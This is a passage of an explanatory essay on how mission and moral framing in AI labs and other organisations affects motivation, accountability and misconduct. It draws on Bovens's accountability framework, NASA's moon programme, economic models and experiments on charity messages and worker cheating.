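# Mission and moral framing in technology organisations: effects on motivation, failure reporting, criticism and accountability

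## What mission and moral framing is, and what accountability requires

Mission framing means describing an organisation's work by the large public purpose it claims to serve. Hospitals, charities, space agencies and many technology companies do it. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say their product could change the course of history and describe their own job as making that change go well. Some of their leaders have also used religious language.

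This language can attract talented recruits and keep them working on a hard task for years. It may also make mistakes harder to admit, or make a colleague who points one out look like an obstacle. Researchers have studied such effects in charities, ordinary firms, space agencies and experiments, but hardly at all inside AI labs, so most conclusions about the labs rely on comparison with those settings.

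### Three degrees of framing

The mildest form of mission and moral framing is a plain mission statement. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it exists to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which replaced earlier wording. Its charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's mission is to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI", according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

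All three sentences name everybody as the beneficiary. None mentions customers or revenue, although all three organisations sell products. Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters oblige directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI adds that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the same result, so on paper a rival could complete the mission.

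Moral framing goes further by describing the work as right or obligatory, so that helping it is good and hindering it is wrong. Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", is a well-known short example. A longer one is Anthropic's page about itself, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which calls shaping the future of AI "a responsibility and a privilege" and lists seven values. Under the last, "Put the mission first", the page describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions" and tells employees that "none of us are bystanders", which puts a duty on each of them personally to act rather than watch harm happen. But the same list also asks staff to assume good intentions when they disagree and to keep in view how badly AI could go, so a moral duty can include a duty to look for problems.

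Sacred language presents a goal as beyond price or describes it in religious terms such as salvation, prophecy or calling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase that AP (2025) included in a survey of religious language in AI. Rituals sometimes accompany such language. Deck (2025) reports in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, twice burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence at company retreats.

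The degree of moral framing might matter when, for example, an engineer asks to delay a launch by two weeks to look into a fault. If the organisation has only a plain mission statement, people argue about the factual question of whether the delay serves the purpose. If they regard the work as a duty, the engineer is also holding up something good, and colleagues may start to question the engineer's motives. If they regard the goal as sacred, they may refuse to weigh it against anything as ordinary as a test schedule. Psychologists call a value that people will not trade for money or convenience a sacred value. Such a value can also support the engineer's request, because if the organisation holds safety sacred, nobody is allowed to weigh safety against the launch date.

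### Religious language in AI, and an objection from inside

Krysta Fauria's August 2025 AP survey includes examples of people who describe AI in religious terms. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, said of it, "It really is godlike." Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted the merger of humans and machines since the 1990s, eventually agreed that AI was a religion for him. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist.

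None of those three runs an AI lab. The most overtly religious descriptions of lab leaders in the survey come from people watching them. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, described the heads of the four big American AI companies as "modern-day prophets" with rival gospels, each claiming that AI is "so dangerous and so scary that I have to do it". (OpenAI's charter allows for success by others, which fits poorly with that description.) Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops AI, was mocking competitors when he said that some in the industry seem to think they are "creating God or something". The words "prophet" and "calling", as applied to Hinton, are the reporter's. AP picked its quotations to fit a theme and did not count anything, so the survey shows that prominent people use such language, but not how often engineers at the labs hear it.

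AP also asked two scholars about it. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, said that "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for revelation and that ancient apocalypses encouraged people in hard times by promising a new world. In that older sense, an essay about AI curing most diseases is as apocalyptic as a warning of extinction. Robert Geraci of Knox College, who published a book called *Apocalyptic AI* in 2010, first noticed the pattern in the early 2000s. He says the language has changed little since then, but he is surprised by how far it has spread.

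In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave four reasons why the company had said so little about the benefits of AI. One was that companies praising their own technology can sound like propagandists, and another was to avoid grandiosity. He disliked hearing AI figures, including company leaders, talk as if they would bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thought it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

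Amodei did not spell out the danger there. The essay also has a competing aim, because Amodei thinks that fear motivates people only so far and that they need a hopeful vision to rally around. It closes by calling the future it describes "a thing of transcendent beauty". Continuations' *Machina Deus*, a critical blog post, describes those words as a return to religious language. That reading relies heavily on one adjective, but the critic has a point, because anyone who sets out to inspire will find it hard to avoid such language.

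In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei applied the same objection to the pessimists. Amodei wrote that some people had come to think about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", and that prophecies of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons as prophecies of salvation. Amodei still uses grand language, calling the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage for the species. The complaint is about certainty and casting oneself as the saviour, and a person can avoid both while still believing that a great deal is at stake.

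### Where the language comes from

There are three common explanations for this way of talking, and they are compatible with one another.

One explanation for the moral framing is that people mean it. Anthropic calls its own position "peculiar" because it builds AI while thinking that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. Hinton left a job at Google before he started warning the public about AI in 2023. Sutskever burned effigies at a company retreat, which is hard to explain as advertising because the audience there is mostly colleagues. These examples are evidence against the idea that the framing is only a sales pitch, though they don't show that the beliefs are correct.

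Still, mission language is useful for raising money and recruiting. When OpenAI set up a new company in 2019, Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that the structure would serve the mission, "in particular to raise more capital". Recruiters also appeal to the stakes of the work. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* invites applications from people who like "hard problems with real stakes". Geraci told AP that Altman now has a financial reason to say that AGI is close, whereas the same fantasy earned hardly any money twenty years ago. Hao is harsher, arguing, in Deck's summary, that OpenAI uses altruistic and utopian rhetoric to justify rapid growth.

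The remaining explanation is that the framing is inherited from religious stories. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets out a six-stage plot common to many religious accounts of the end of the world: a flawed present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is in doubt, a rescue and a paradise. Thelot finds all six stages in talk about AI and traces them through earlier futurists such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to make a superintelligent system share human values.

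The parallel is real, but it doesn't support Thelot's conclusion that the warnings should concern policymakers less, because the age of a story is not evidence about the thing it describes. A warning about a new virus has much the same plot, with a vaccine as the rescue, and some viruses do kill millions of people.

Fundraising can't have created the language, because Kurzweil was making these predictions in the 1990s and Geraci was hearing such language in the early 2000s, before there was much money in it. Money better explains why so many people now use it. Belief and habit probably account for most of the content.

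### Why real stakes do not settle the matter

Even if the labs are right about the stakes, their language could have side effects, because a true statement can change the behaviour of people who hear it every day. Reminding nurses on a children's cancer ward each morning that their work saves lives, which it does, might help them through a long shift. It might also make one of them slower to report a colleague's dosing error. Finding out whether either effect occurs would require studying the nurses' behaviour, because knowledge about cancer can't establish it.

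The same separation applies to sceptics. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy can't conclude that talk about AGI corrupts the people who believe in it, because those people might be wrong about AGI and still be careful and candid. If anything, believers have more reason than sceptics to worry about the side effects of such talk. A hidden fault in a harmless product costs a company some money, but a hidden fault in a technology as dangerous as Anthropic thinks AI may be could do far more harm.

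### What accountability requires

A lab that works "for humanity" has named who should benefit but not who it must answer to. Humanity as a whole can't question the explanations the lab gives for its decisions.

The standard way to make this precise comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had turned into a dustbin for good intentions. People used it to praise an organisation for being open, fair or responsive, which made it nearly impossible to check whether an organisation was accountable or not. Bovens proposed to treat accountability as a relationship with definite parts:

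- **An actor**, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question.
- **A forum**, meaning a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The general public is too vague to be one.
- **An account.** The actor has to explain and justify what it did, and must feel obliged to. Propaganda doesn't count.
- **A judgement**, which the forum reaches after it has had the chance to ask questions.
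- **Possible consequences** for the actor.

A lab that publishes safety test results for a new model is being transparent, but by Bovens's definition it is not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the results. A regulator might read them and ask why the lab skipped a test, but the lab is still not accountable if it is free to ignore the question. It becomes accountable if the regulator can fine it over a bad answer, even if the regulator never does so, because the possibility of consequences is enough. Anthropic publishes a Public Benefit Report on what it does for the public, and whether that report makes it accountable depends on who can question Anthropic about it and what they could do about the answers.

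Bovens allows for consequences that are quite informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. They may also come from somebody other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish a failing agency can expose it and leave a parliament to apply pressure. Similarly, outside evaluators, the independent bodies that test a lab's models or examine its conduct, can help hold the lab accountable without powers of their own if a government, a board or a large customer will act on what they find. Bovens classes asking the public for its views on a future policy as consultation rather than accountability, because accountability looks back at conduct.

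Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his scheme also fits private companies. It is harder to apply to them because, while a government agency usually answers to a parliament, people disagree about which outsiders, if any, a lab owes an explanation.

Self-criticism, the internal counterpart to accountability, is an organisation's practice of looking for its own errors, discussing them and acting on what it finds. A company can do this well without answering to any outside forum, and a company with a strict regulator can have staff who keep quiet. Accountability and self-criticism often help each other, because a forum can judge only what it knows about, and much of that starts with an employee noticing a fault. They can also conflict, since people who expect punishment have a reason to hide things. Bovens suggests judging accountability arrangements by whether they help an organisation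 to learn, as well as by whether they support democratic control and check the abuse of power.

### What to look for, and what the evidence can show

Mission language could affect motivation, the reporting of failures and the treatment of critics. Motivation covers who joins, how hard they work and whether they stay, and improving it is the main benefit an organisation can hope for. The reporting of failures determines whether bad news reaches anybody who can act on it, and the treatment of critics determines whether anyone inside keeps asking awkward questions. Greater motivation may or may not come with worse reporting or worse treatment of critics, so each of the three needs its own evidence.

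Randomised experiments provide the best evidence of whether mission framing changes behaviour. Researchers give some people a message about the purpose of a task, give others a neutral message, and compare what they do. Most participants, though, are strangers to the organisation doing a short job for modest pay. An AI researcher may hear about the mission for years, earn a great deal and have chosen the employer partly for its mission. The message could affect such a person much more than it affects the participants, or hardly at all because the person already believes in the mission. Experiments in firms and charities come closer to an AI researcher's situation, but the work is usually simpler than AI research and the claimed stakes are far smaller.

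Surveys reach people in long careers and demanding jobs, but they are weak at showing which way causation runs. If employees who believe in the mission also work longer hours, the belief may have led them to work more, or they may have come to believe in the mission because they needed a reason for working so much.

Official inquiries into accidents, especially at space agencies, offer the fullest record of who knew what and when. Engineers at these agencies resemble AI researchers in some useful ways, since both do hard technical work to deadlines and for a grand public purpose. But governments set up inquiries after disasters, not after an engineer's warning stops a launch in time, so inquiries can show how warnings get lost but are a poor guide to how often that happens.

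The only direct evidence from AI labs is published policies, court filings, resignation letters, open letters and interviews, and interested parties produced nearly all of it. People who speak out have often left or fallen out with the company, and people who stay have salaries and shares to protect. The effect of mission and moral language is also hard to separate from the effects of money, rivalry and haste, all of which are common in labs. A claim about AI labs is best supported when an experiment has isolated the effect and people with different interests describe the same pattern inside a lab.

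## How a mission attracts and motivates researchers

Mission framing's effect on motivation has the best experimental evidence of any of its effects. In several experiments, people who heard that a job served a good purpose were more likely to apply, did more work or asked for less money. But those jobs were short and simple, whereas a lab has to keep specialists motivated for years with a goal that none of them can reach alone. The best-known study of that problem is about NASA, the American space agency, in the 1960s.

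### How NASA connected daily work to the moon

INSEAD Knowledge's *How Great Leaders Make Work Meaningful* opens with a popular story in which President Kennedy asks a custodian at NASA headquarters why he is working so late. The custodian replies that he isn't mopping the floors, he's putting a man on the moon. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the quotation is apocryphal, but Andrew Carton, a management professor at the Wharton School, found real NASA employees, including secretaries, who said much the same thing. Carton used the custodian's reply as the title of his 2018 study of how NASA's leaders talked to their staff.

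Carton told Knowledge at Wharton that research on inspiring visions has produced surprisingly mixed results. Carton argues that this is because the most inspiring purposes are huge and timeless, while most jobs consist of small, specific tasks with short deadlines. The grander the purpose, the harder it is for employees to see how their own work relates to it. Some then become cynical, and a speech meant to motivate them leaves them less motivated.

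NASA began with three broad aims: to improve space technology, gain a lead over the Soviet Union, and advance science by exploring the solar system. Kennedy kept only the exploration. He then turned it into a concrete goal with a deadline, to land a man on the moon and bring him back safely before the decade ended. He set out just three stages on the way, which became the objectives of the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes: putting a person into orbit, joining two spacecraft in space, and reaching lunar orbit. Kennedy also kept linking the landing to the ideals behind it, for instance by talking as if knowledge and peace were waiting on the moon.

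Having a single goal helped people who worked alone as well as teams. Someone stitching a spacesuit could see that a colleague's wiring also served the moon landing. With two or three official purposes, it would have been much harder to see how the jobs fitted together. It also helped that the goal was split into only three stages. Managers often divide a daunting goal into many parts so that people can forget the whole and concentrate on the next part. Three stages were enough to make the landing seem possible, which even Neil Armstrong had doubted in the early 1960s, but few enough that people kept thinking about the moon.

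This account is plausible, but it comes from one case. Carton inferred it from archives, interviews, documentary footage and books, without a similar agency with a vaguer goal for comparison. NASA also had a Cold War rival and a great deal of public money. Some employees described the period as the most meaningful of their working lives, but they made that judgement after they knew the landing had succeeded. A strong sense of purpose did not make the work safe, since three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in 1967.

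The missions of AI labs look more like NASA's aims before Kennedy narrowed them. People can't see AGI as they could see the moon, and "benefits all of humanity" has no deadline. Model releases are concrete goals with dates, and an engineer can easily see how this week's work helps the next one. It is harder to see how a week's work serves the word "safely" in Anthropic's mission, because safety work often succeeds when nothing goes wrong. If Carton is right, a lab needs to work especially hard to connect safety work to the mission, or staff may come to see launches as the mission.

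### Experiments on effort, pay and applicants

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) is the cleanest test of whether purpose increases effort. Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They all had the same job, clicking on the centre of each cell in a medical image, and none knew it was an experiment.

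One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were marking tumour cells for researchers who had more images than they could label. A control group was told only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group got the same instructions as the control group, plus a warning that nobody would keep their labels. Participants earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, so each person eventually had to decide whether to keep working for less.

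Among people who knew about the tumours, 80.6% labelled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of the control group and 72.3% of those who expected their labels to be discarded. Knowing the medical purpose also raised the share of people who labelled five or more images by 8.5 percentage points, an increase of about 23%, but had no significant effect on accuracy. People who expected their labels to be discarded labelled about as many images as the control group, but were less accurate by about 7 percentage points.

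Chandler and Kapelner found that a good purpose led people to do more work of the same quality, while pointlessness made them careless. This is only moderately encouraging for a lab, where carefully checking one result can be more useful than running five extra experiments. They also warn that their findings don't easily extend to long-term jobs.

A good cause can also lower the pay people ask for. In the first experiment in Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), most of the 434 American workers recruited on Mechanical Turk read about their employer's donations to charity. Everyone then listed the payments they would accept for a one-minute task. They had reason to answer honestly, because the offer would come afterwards and anyone who had ruled out that amount would lose the job. Those who had read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average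 and the others for 15.8 cents, a difference that was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

The other experiment used Elance, a site where freelancers bid for larger jobs. A real start-up told some of its 79 applicants that it wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Those who saw this message bid $73 on average, compared with $131 for those who didn't. Extreme bids explain part of that gap. After excluding the highest and lowest 2% and adjusting for the applicants' characteristics, Burbano estimated a difference of about $33. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may itself have affected the bids.

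Neither message said that the task itself did any good. The Mechanical Turk workers who asked for the lowest pay tended to be those who took the donations as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well. This correlation in survey answers is only suggestive, but it offers a less flattering explanation of why a mission attracts people. An applicant who accepts a lower salary from a company with a moral mission may simply expect a decent boss, which even a completely selfish person would value. A message about charity can also get people to do more than the job requires. In *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019), such a message made online workers more willing to complete extra work, and those who cared most about helping others responded most strongly.

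None of this shows whether a mission changes people's behaviour or just attracts different people. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. They set up a real data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities and emailed details of the job to 1,103 people who had replied. The emails offered either $11 or $15 an hour. Some included four extra sentences explaining that the firm worked for charitable clients, such as projects to improve education for poor children, and charged them at cost.

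With the lower wage and no charitable message, 30% of people applied. Adding the message raised this to 38%, adding $4 an hour raised it to 41%, and adding both raised it to 49%. Across the whole sample, the message increased applications by 24%, three quarters of the effect of the pay rise.

The firm then hired 170 of the applicants to record details from street photographs for up to ten days. All of them saw a reminder of the charitable work on alternate days, whichever email had recruited them. This let Hedblom and colleagues compare the same person on days with and without a reminder, and compare people who had applied after different emails. They estimate that the message attracted people who took 15% less time over each photograph and were about 4% more accurate. On days with a reminder, workers took 24% less time per photograph and wasted less time between photographs, while their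 accuracy hardly changed. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a statistical model of how people choose to work.

In both this experiment and the tumour study, telling people about a purpose led them to do more work but did not make them noticeably more careful. The small gain in accuracy at the data-entry firm came from a change in who applied. Higher pay improved accuracy more than the charitable message did, by attracting people who were about 13% more accurate. The recruits who had read about the charities worked about 20 minutes a day less than the others, apparently because they valued their free time more.

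### A model of a shared mission

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, a 2005 economics paper, asked what an employer should pay someone who already cares about the mission. In the simplest version of their model, one employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the chance of success, and effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, so θ measures how much the worker shares the mission. The employer can't observe effort and therefore pays a bonus, b, only if the project succeeds. (There is also a fixed wage, which the employer keeps as low as possible and which is zero here.)

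If the project succeeds, the worker gains the bonus and the satisfaction. The worker's expected gain is therefore e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is largest when

e = b + θ.

The employer keeps π − b from a success and expects to gain (π − b)(b + θ). A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves less of it for the employer. The best compromise is

b = (π − θ)/2,

and effort is then (π + θ)/2. If the worker cares more about success than the employer does, the best bonus is zero.

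Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. If the worker's motivation, θ, rises from 0 to 0.2, the bonus falls to 0.2 and the chance of success rises to 40%. The lower bonus offsets half of the extra motivation, so effort rises by only the other half. The worker's expected gain, counting the satisfaction and the cost of effort, still rises from 0.045 to 0.08, but the employer's rises more, from 0.09 to 0.16.

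These results assume that the worker has no good alternative. If another employer offers a job worth u to the worker, the first employer has to match it. A worker who chooses the best effort level, e, gains e²/2, so matching the offer requires e = √(2u) and a bonus of √(2u) − θ. The outside offer alone then determines how hard the worker tries, and sharing the mission only lowers the bonus the employer has to pay. The figures below are for an offer worth 0.125.

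| Worker's alternatives | Value of mission to worker (θ) | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Good | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

When workers have poor job alternatives, organisations that pay smaller bonuses can have harder-working staff. Any given worker would still try harder for a bigger bonus, but a comparison across organisations could wrongly suggest that bonuses reduce effort. Besley and Ghatak cite studies showing that American for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit ones do, which also fits the model. This evidence tests the direction of the effect but not its size.

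The model treats θ as fixed, so it can't show whether a speech by a lab's chief executive would raise it. It also treats effort as a single quantity, so it can't show how researchers divide their effort between finishing a project and looking for what is wrong with it.

### Why a shared mission makes change harder

In the model, people end up working for employers whose mission they share, because such pairs produce more than mismatched ones. This matching makes an organisation productive but also resistant to change. An ordinary company adopts any change that raises its own payoff, π. An employer whose staff care about the mission also depends on their motivation, θ, so it adopts a change only if π + θ rises.

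For the motivated worker with poor alternatives, π is 0.6 and θ is 0.2. Suppose a reorganisation raises π to 0.65, but the worker dislikes the new direction and θ falls to 0.1. Then π + θ drops from 0.8 to 0.75, and the employer's expected gain falls from 0.16 to about 0.14. The employer does better not to reorganise, even though the project would look more valuable in the accounts. Besley and Ghatak suggest that this is one reason why public bureaucracies seem so conservative.

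Staff who joined a lab to make AI safe might resist a plan to release models faster, and staff who joined to cure diseases with AI might resist a plan to slow down. The same mathematical model explains why both groups defend their mission, but whether their resistance is good depends on whether the proposed change was a good one.

In the model, an employer and a worker who prefer different missions can agree on one halfway between. Neither gets exactly the mission they prefer, but the worker stays motivated. The organisation can also recruit staff who like the new direction while others leave. Morale would suffer until the new staff arrived, and someone who measured it before then might wrongly conclude that the change had failed.

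### When work becomes a duty

Motivated workers in the model enjoy the project's success, accept a lower bonus and are still better off. People with a calling, meaning work they feel morally bound to do whatever the pay, have a more complicated experience. In the best-known study of them, *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers, then tested what the interviews had suggested by surveying keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada.

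Zookeepers with a strong sense of calling identified more closely with their occupation and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to give up pay, personal time and comfort for it. Bunderson and Thompson compare this to the Protestant reformers' idea of a calling as work a person has a duty to do, not merely work they enjoy. Zookeepers are an unusual group, but BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* extends the point to any organisation with strong values, where seeing work as a calling "can complicate things".

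A worker who merely likes the mission can compare offers and leave for a better one. Other offers are less attractive to someone who feels a duty to the mission and would feel guilty about leaving. In the model, this moves them towards the top half of the table, where the employer has more of the bargaining power. An employer could take advantage of this without bad intentions, simply by noticing that some people always agree to work weekends.

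These keepers also held their zoos to a higher standard, which makes management harder but may benefit everyone else. A keeper who has given up money for the animals has a strong reason to object when the zoo treats them badly. Moral framing can therefore lead employees to accept lower pay while expecting more of their employer. As with other surveys, though, the causation could run the other way, with the sacrifices producing the sense of calling.

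Other people's attitudes can add to the pressure. *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies and a meta-analysis on how people judge the treatment of workers. Participants thought it more legitimate to ask a worker to do unpaid overtime, or demeaning tasks outside the job description, when they believed the worker was passionate about the job. They tended to assume that such a worker would have volunteered anyway, and that the work was its own reward. According to KQED, the research involved more than 2,400 participants, who were also more accepting of a passionate worker having to sacrifice sleep and family time.

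Participants also made the reverse inference. When they learned that an employer was exploiting someone, they were more likely to assume that the person was passionate about the work. A manager who reasons this way could treat a team's exhaustion as a sign of its commitment. Kim and colleagues measured judgements mostly about people the participants would never meet, so their results don't show how often real managers do this. Still, high salaries won't remove the risk, because a well-paid engineer can lose every weekend to work that everyone assumes they enjoy.

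### Why high pay hides the effect at AI labs

AI labs pay their researchers very well, and rival employers want the same people. That puts these researchers in the lower half of the table, where a shared mission reduces the pay they need but has no effect on effort. If the model is roughly right, the evidence that a lab's staff believe in its mission would be that they accept less pay to work there than they would elsewhere. Working until midnight would not be evidence, because equally well-paid people who didn't care about the mission would stay just as late.

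The discount is hard to measure because salary figures don't include the offers people turned down. Suppose a researcher chooses $2 million a year at a lab over $3 million at an advertising company. The researcher may be giving up the extra million for the mission, but may also expect the lab's shares to rise, or want access to more computing power or better colleagues.

Scientists also give up pay for reasons other than helping people. Chandler and Kapelner cite a study by Scott Stern of job offers to recent PhD graduates, who wanted higher wages to take private research jobs with less intellectual freedom. Burbano cites research showing that better-qualified scientists will give up more pay for the chance to publish. This evidence is much more relevant to AI researchers than results from a one-minute task on Mechanical Turk, and it suggests that part of any pay researchers give up is in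 exchange for interesting work.

In the model, the worker's alternative is a job with no mission, but an AI researcher's best alternative may be a rival lab that also promises to benefit humanity. If the researcher finds both promises equally convincing, neither lab can use its mission to hire them for less money. The mission might still keep them from working in advertising or finance, so it could matter a great deal for the field while having little effect on any one lab's salaries.

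Retention is just as ambiguous. People may stay because they believe in the mission or because they are waiting for shares, and OpenAI at one time tied departing employees' equity to exit agreements. People who leave may have lost interest, but the research on zookeepers suggests that the strongest believers may also leave because the organisation has fallen short of their standards. Comparing labs' retention rates won't distinguish these cases without good information about why people left and where they went.

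Mission probably affects who applies to AI labs, since four sentences about it had a large effect on applications to an unknown data-entry firm. It is much less clear that mission makes highly paid researchers work harder once hired. A lab could test this by copying Hedblom and colleagues. It would offer similar applicants the same pay, mention the mission to half of them, and follow the people it hires. It should count the faults they report as well as their output, because none of these experiments measured whether people attracted by a good cause were any more willing to report problems.

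## How belief in a good cause can excuse misconduct

In several experiments, workers did more work when they were told about a good cause. John List, an economist who helped set up the data-entry firm with charitable clients, found that such a message can also lead workers to cheat.

A good cause might encourage misconduct in three ways. People who have done something good, or feel connected to something good, may allow themselves to behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. People devoted to an organisation may lie or hide things to benefit it. And people who are sure that their colleagues are good may stop checking what those colleagues do. The evidence comes from studies of online gig workers, surveys of employees and interviews with charity staff, and none of it comes from AI labs.

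### A charity message that increased cheating

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe ten images of short passages from old German books. They offered most workers $1.20, paying a tenth when the worker accepted the job and the rest after the worker submitted all ten transcriptions. They also approved everyone's work in advance, so nobody had to worry about a bad rating.

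This left two easy ways to cheat. A worker could take the 12-cent advance and leave, or skip a readable image without losing pay by reporting it as unreadable. List and Momeni counted a worker who did either as a cheater. One image in ten really was too blurred to read, but they knew which ones.

After accepting the job, some workers read that the firm cared about education and would give the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. Some of them also read that the firm was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". A comparison group read nothing about charity.

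*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, published in 2021 and covering just over 1,500 workers, reports that 20.9% of the comparison group cheated, compared with 25.9% of those who read either version of the message, an increase of 24%. The headline figure in the 2017 working paper is 20%, apparently because it includes a third charity group, who learned about the donation before deciding whether to take the job. Only 22.6% of that group cheated, and averaging all three charity groups gives an increase of about 19%.

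Most of the extra cheating was minor. The share of workers who falsely called an image unreadable rose from 5.6% to 8.7%, while the share who took the advance and didn't finish hardly changed. The average cheater skipped fewer images after reading about the charity (6.6 compared with 7.4), and the images people did transcribe contained about as many errors as before.

Cheating was most common, at 27.1%, among workers who read that the donation was on their behalf. When the firm said only that it was donating, the rate was 24.7%, which was not significantly higher than in the comparison group. This pattern fits moral licensing, because workers who could take some credit for the donation could use it to excuse a small lie. But the difference in cheating between the two wordings could easily have been due to chance, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

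List and Momeni use a short model to show why the effect could go either way. Let B′ be what a worker gains from cheating a little more, G′ the extra guilt, and A the reluctance to harm an employer who seems kind. The worker keeps cheating until

B′ = G′ + A.

A charitable message increases workers' goodwill towards their employer because the employer seems kinder. It may also reduce their guilt about cheating because they already feel like good people. Cheating increases only if the drop in guilt is larger than the rise in goodwill.

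Suppose skipping an image saves a worker effort worth 10 cents but causes guilt equivalent to losing 7 cents and reluctance equivalent to losing 4. The two feelings total 11 cents, so the worker transcribes the image. If the message raises reluctance to 5 cents but lowers guilt to 4, the total falls to 9 cents and the worker skips the image. If guilt falls only to 6.5 cents, the total rises to 11.5 cents and the worker has even less reason to cheat than before. We can't use the model to predict which will happen unless we know how much the message affects each feeling.

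List and Momeni also tested what happens when an employer pays for its charity by cutting wages. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, moving 5% of the wage to charity increased the share of cheaters by 25%, and moving more than a quarter of it increased the share by 53%. Lower pay tends to increase cheating anyway, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the charity. They are a warning to organisations that offer a mission instead of money, though the leading AI labs mostly don't do this.

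### Experiments that found the opposite

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, asked 697 Mechanical Turk workers to make five market-research calls for an eyewear company. Some read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, while others read about an ordinary two-for-one offer. About half of each group also signed a pledge to report their calls honestly.

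Burbano and Chiles secretly owned all the phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they could check whether workers had left the messages they reported. They also knew that anyone claiming the 25-cent bonus for a completed survey had invented the answers. More than 60% of workers misreported something, and roughly 45% attempted none of the five calls but said they had made them all.

Workers misreported about 2.5 voicemails on average. Reading about the free glasses reduced this by 0.37 after adjustment for workers' characteristics, and by 0.65 among people who hadn't signed the pledge. The pledge alone had a similar effect. The company's good work seems to have made some people less willing to cut corners, but neither it nor the pledge visibly reduced the more serious lie, which was making up survey answers to claim a bonus.

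Burbano and Chiles also had about 200 full-time American employees imagine doing this job. Among those who read about the free glasses, people who agreed that the employer was doing good said they would be less likely to lie, apparently because they would feel bad about it, while people who didn't agree said they would be more likely to lie. A charitable message can therefore backfire without any moral licensing, by annoying people who don't believe it. These answers were hypothetical, though, and the gig workers showed no such backlash.

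A larger experiment gave similar but less striking results. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired 3,907 workers to fill in contact forms on five interior designers' websites, which the researchers secretly ran. Of the workers who saw no message about values, 22.0% falsely said they had filled in at least one form, compared with 18.8% of those who read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to help the community and the environment. The difference was statistically significant only after Burbano and Chiles adjusted for workers' characteristics.

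Some workers also read that the employer would check 5% of submissions. This warning reduced false bonus claims from 10.7% to 6.9%, but messages about values made little further difference when workers had also read the warning. Those workers were less likely to agree that the employer trusted them (72.3% compared with 78.1%), which may be why they didn't respond to the employer's messages about values. An organisation that combines a shared mission with strict checks may therefore get less from the mission than it expects.

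### Why the results might differ

The two larger experiments are easiest to compare by the share of workers who cheated on the main task.

| Experiment | Message | Cheated without message | Cheated with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Momeni | Firm donates | 20.9% | 24.7% |
| List and Momeni | Firm donates on workers' behalf | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Burbano and Chiles (2022) | Firm donates | 22.0% | 18.8% |

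The closest comparison is between the two messages in which the firm simply donates. Cheating rose by 3.8 percentage points in one experiment and fell by 3.2 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant before adjustment. Chance could explain much of the difference between the two results.

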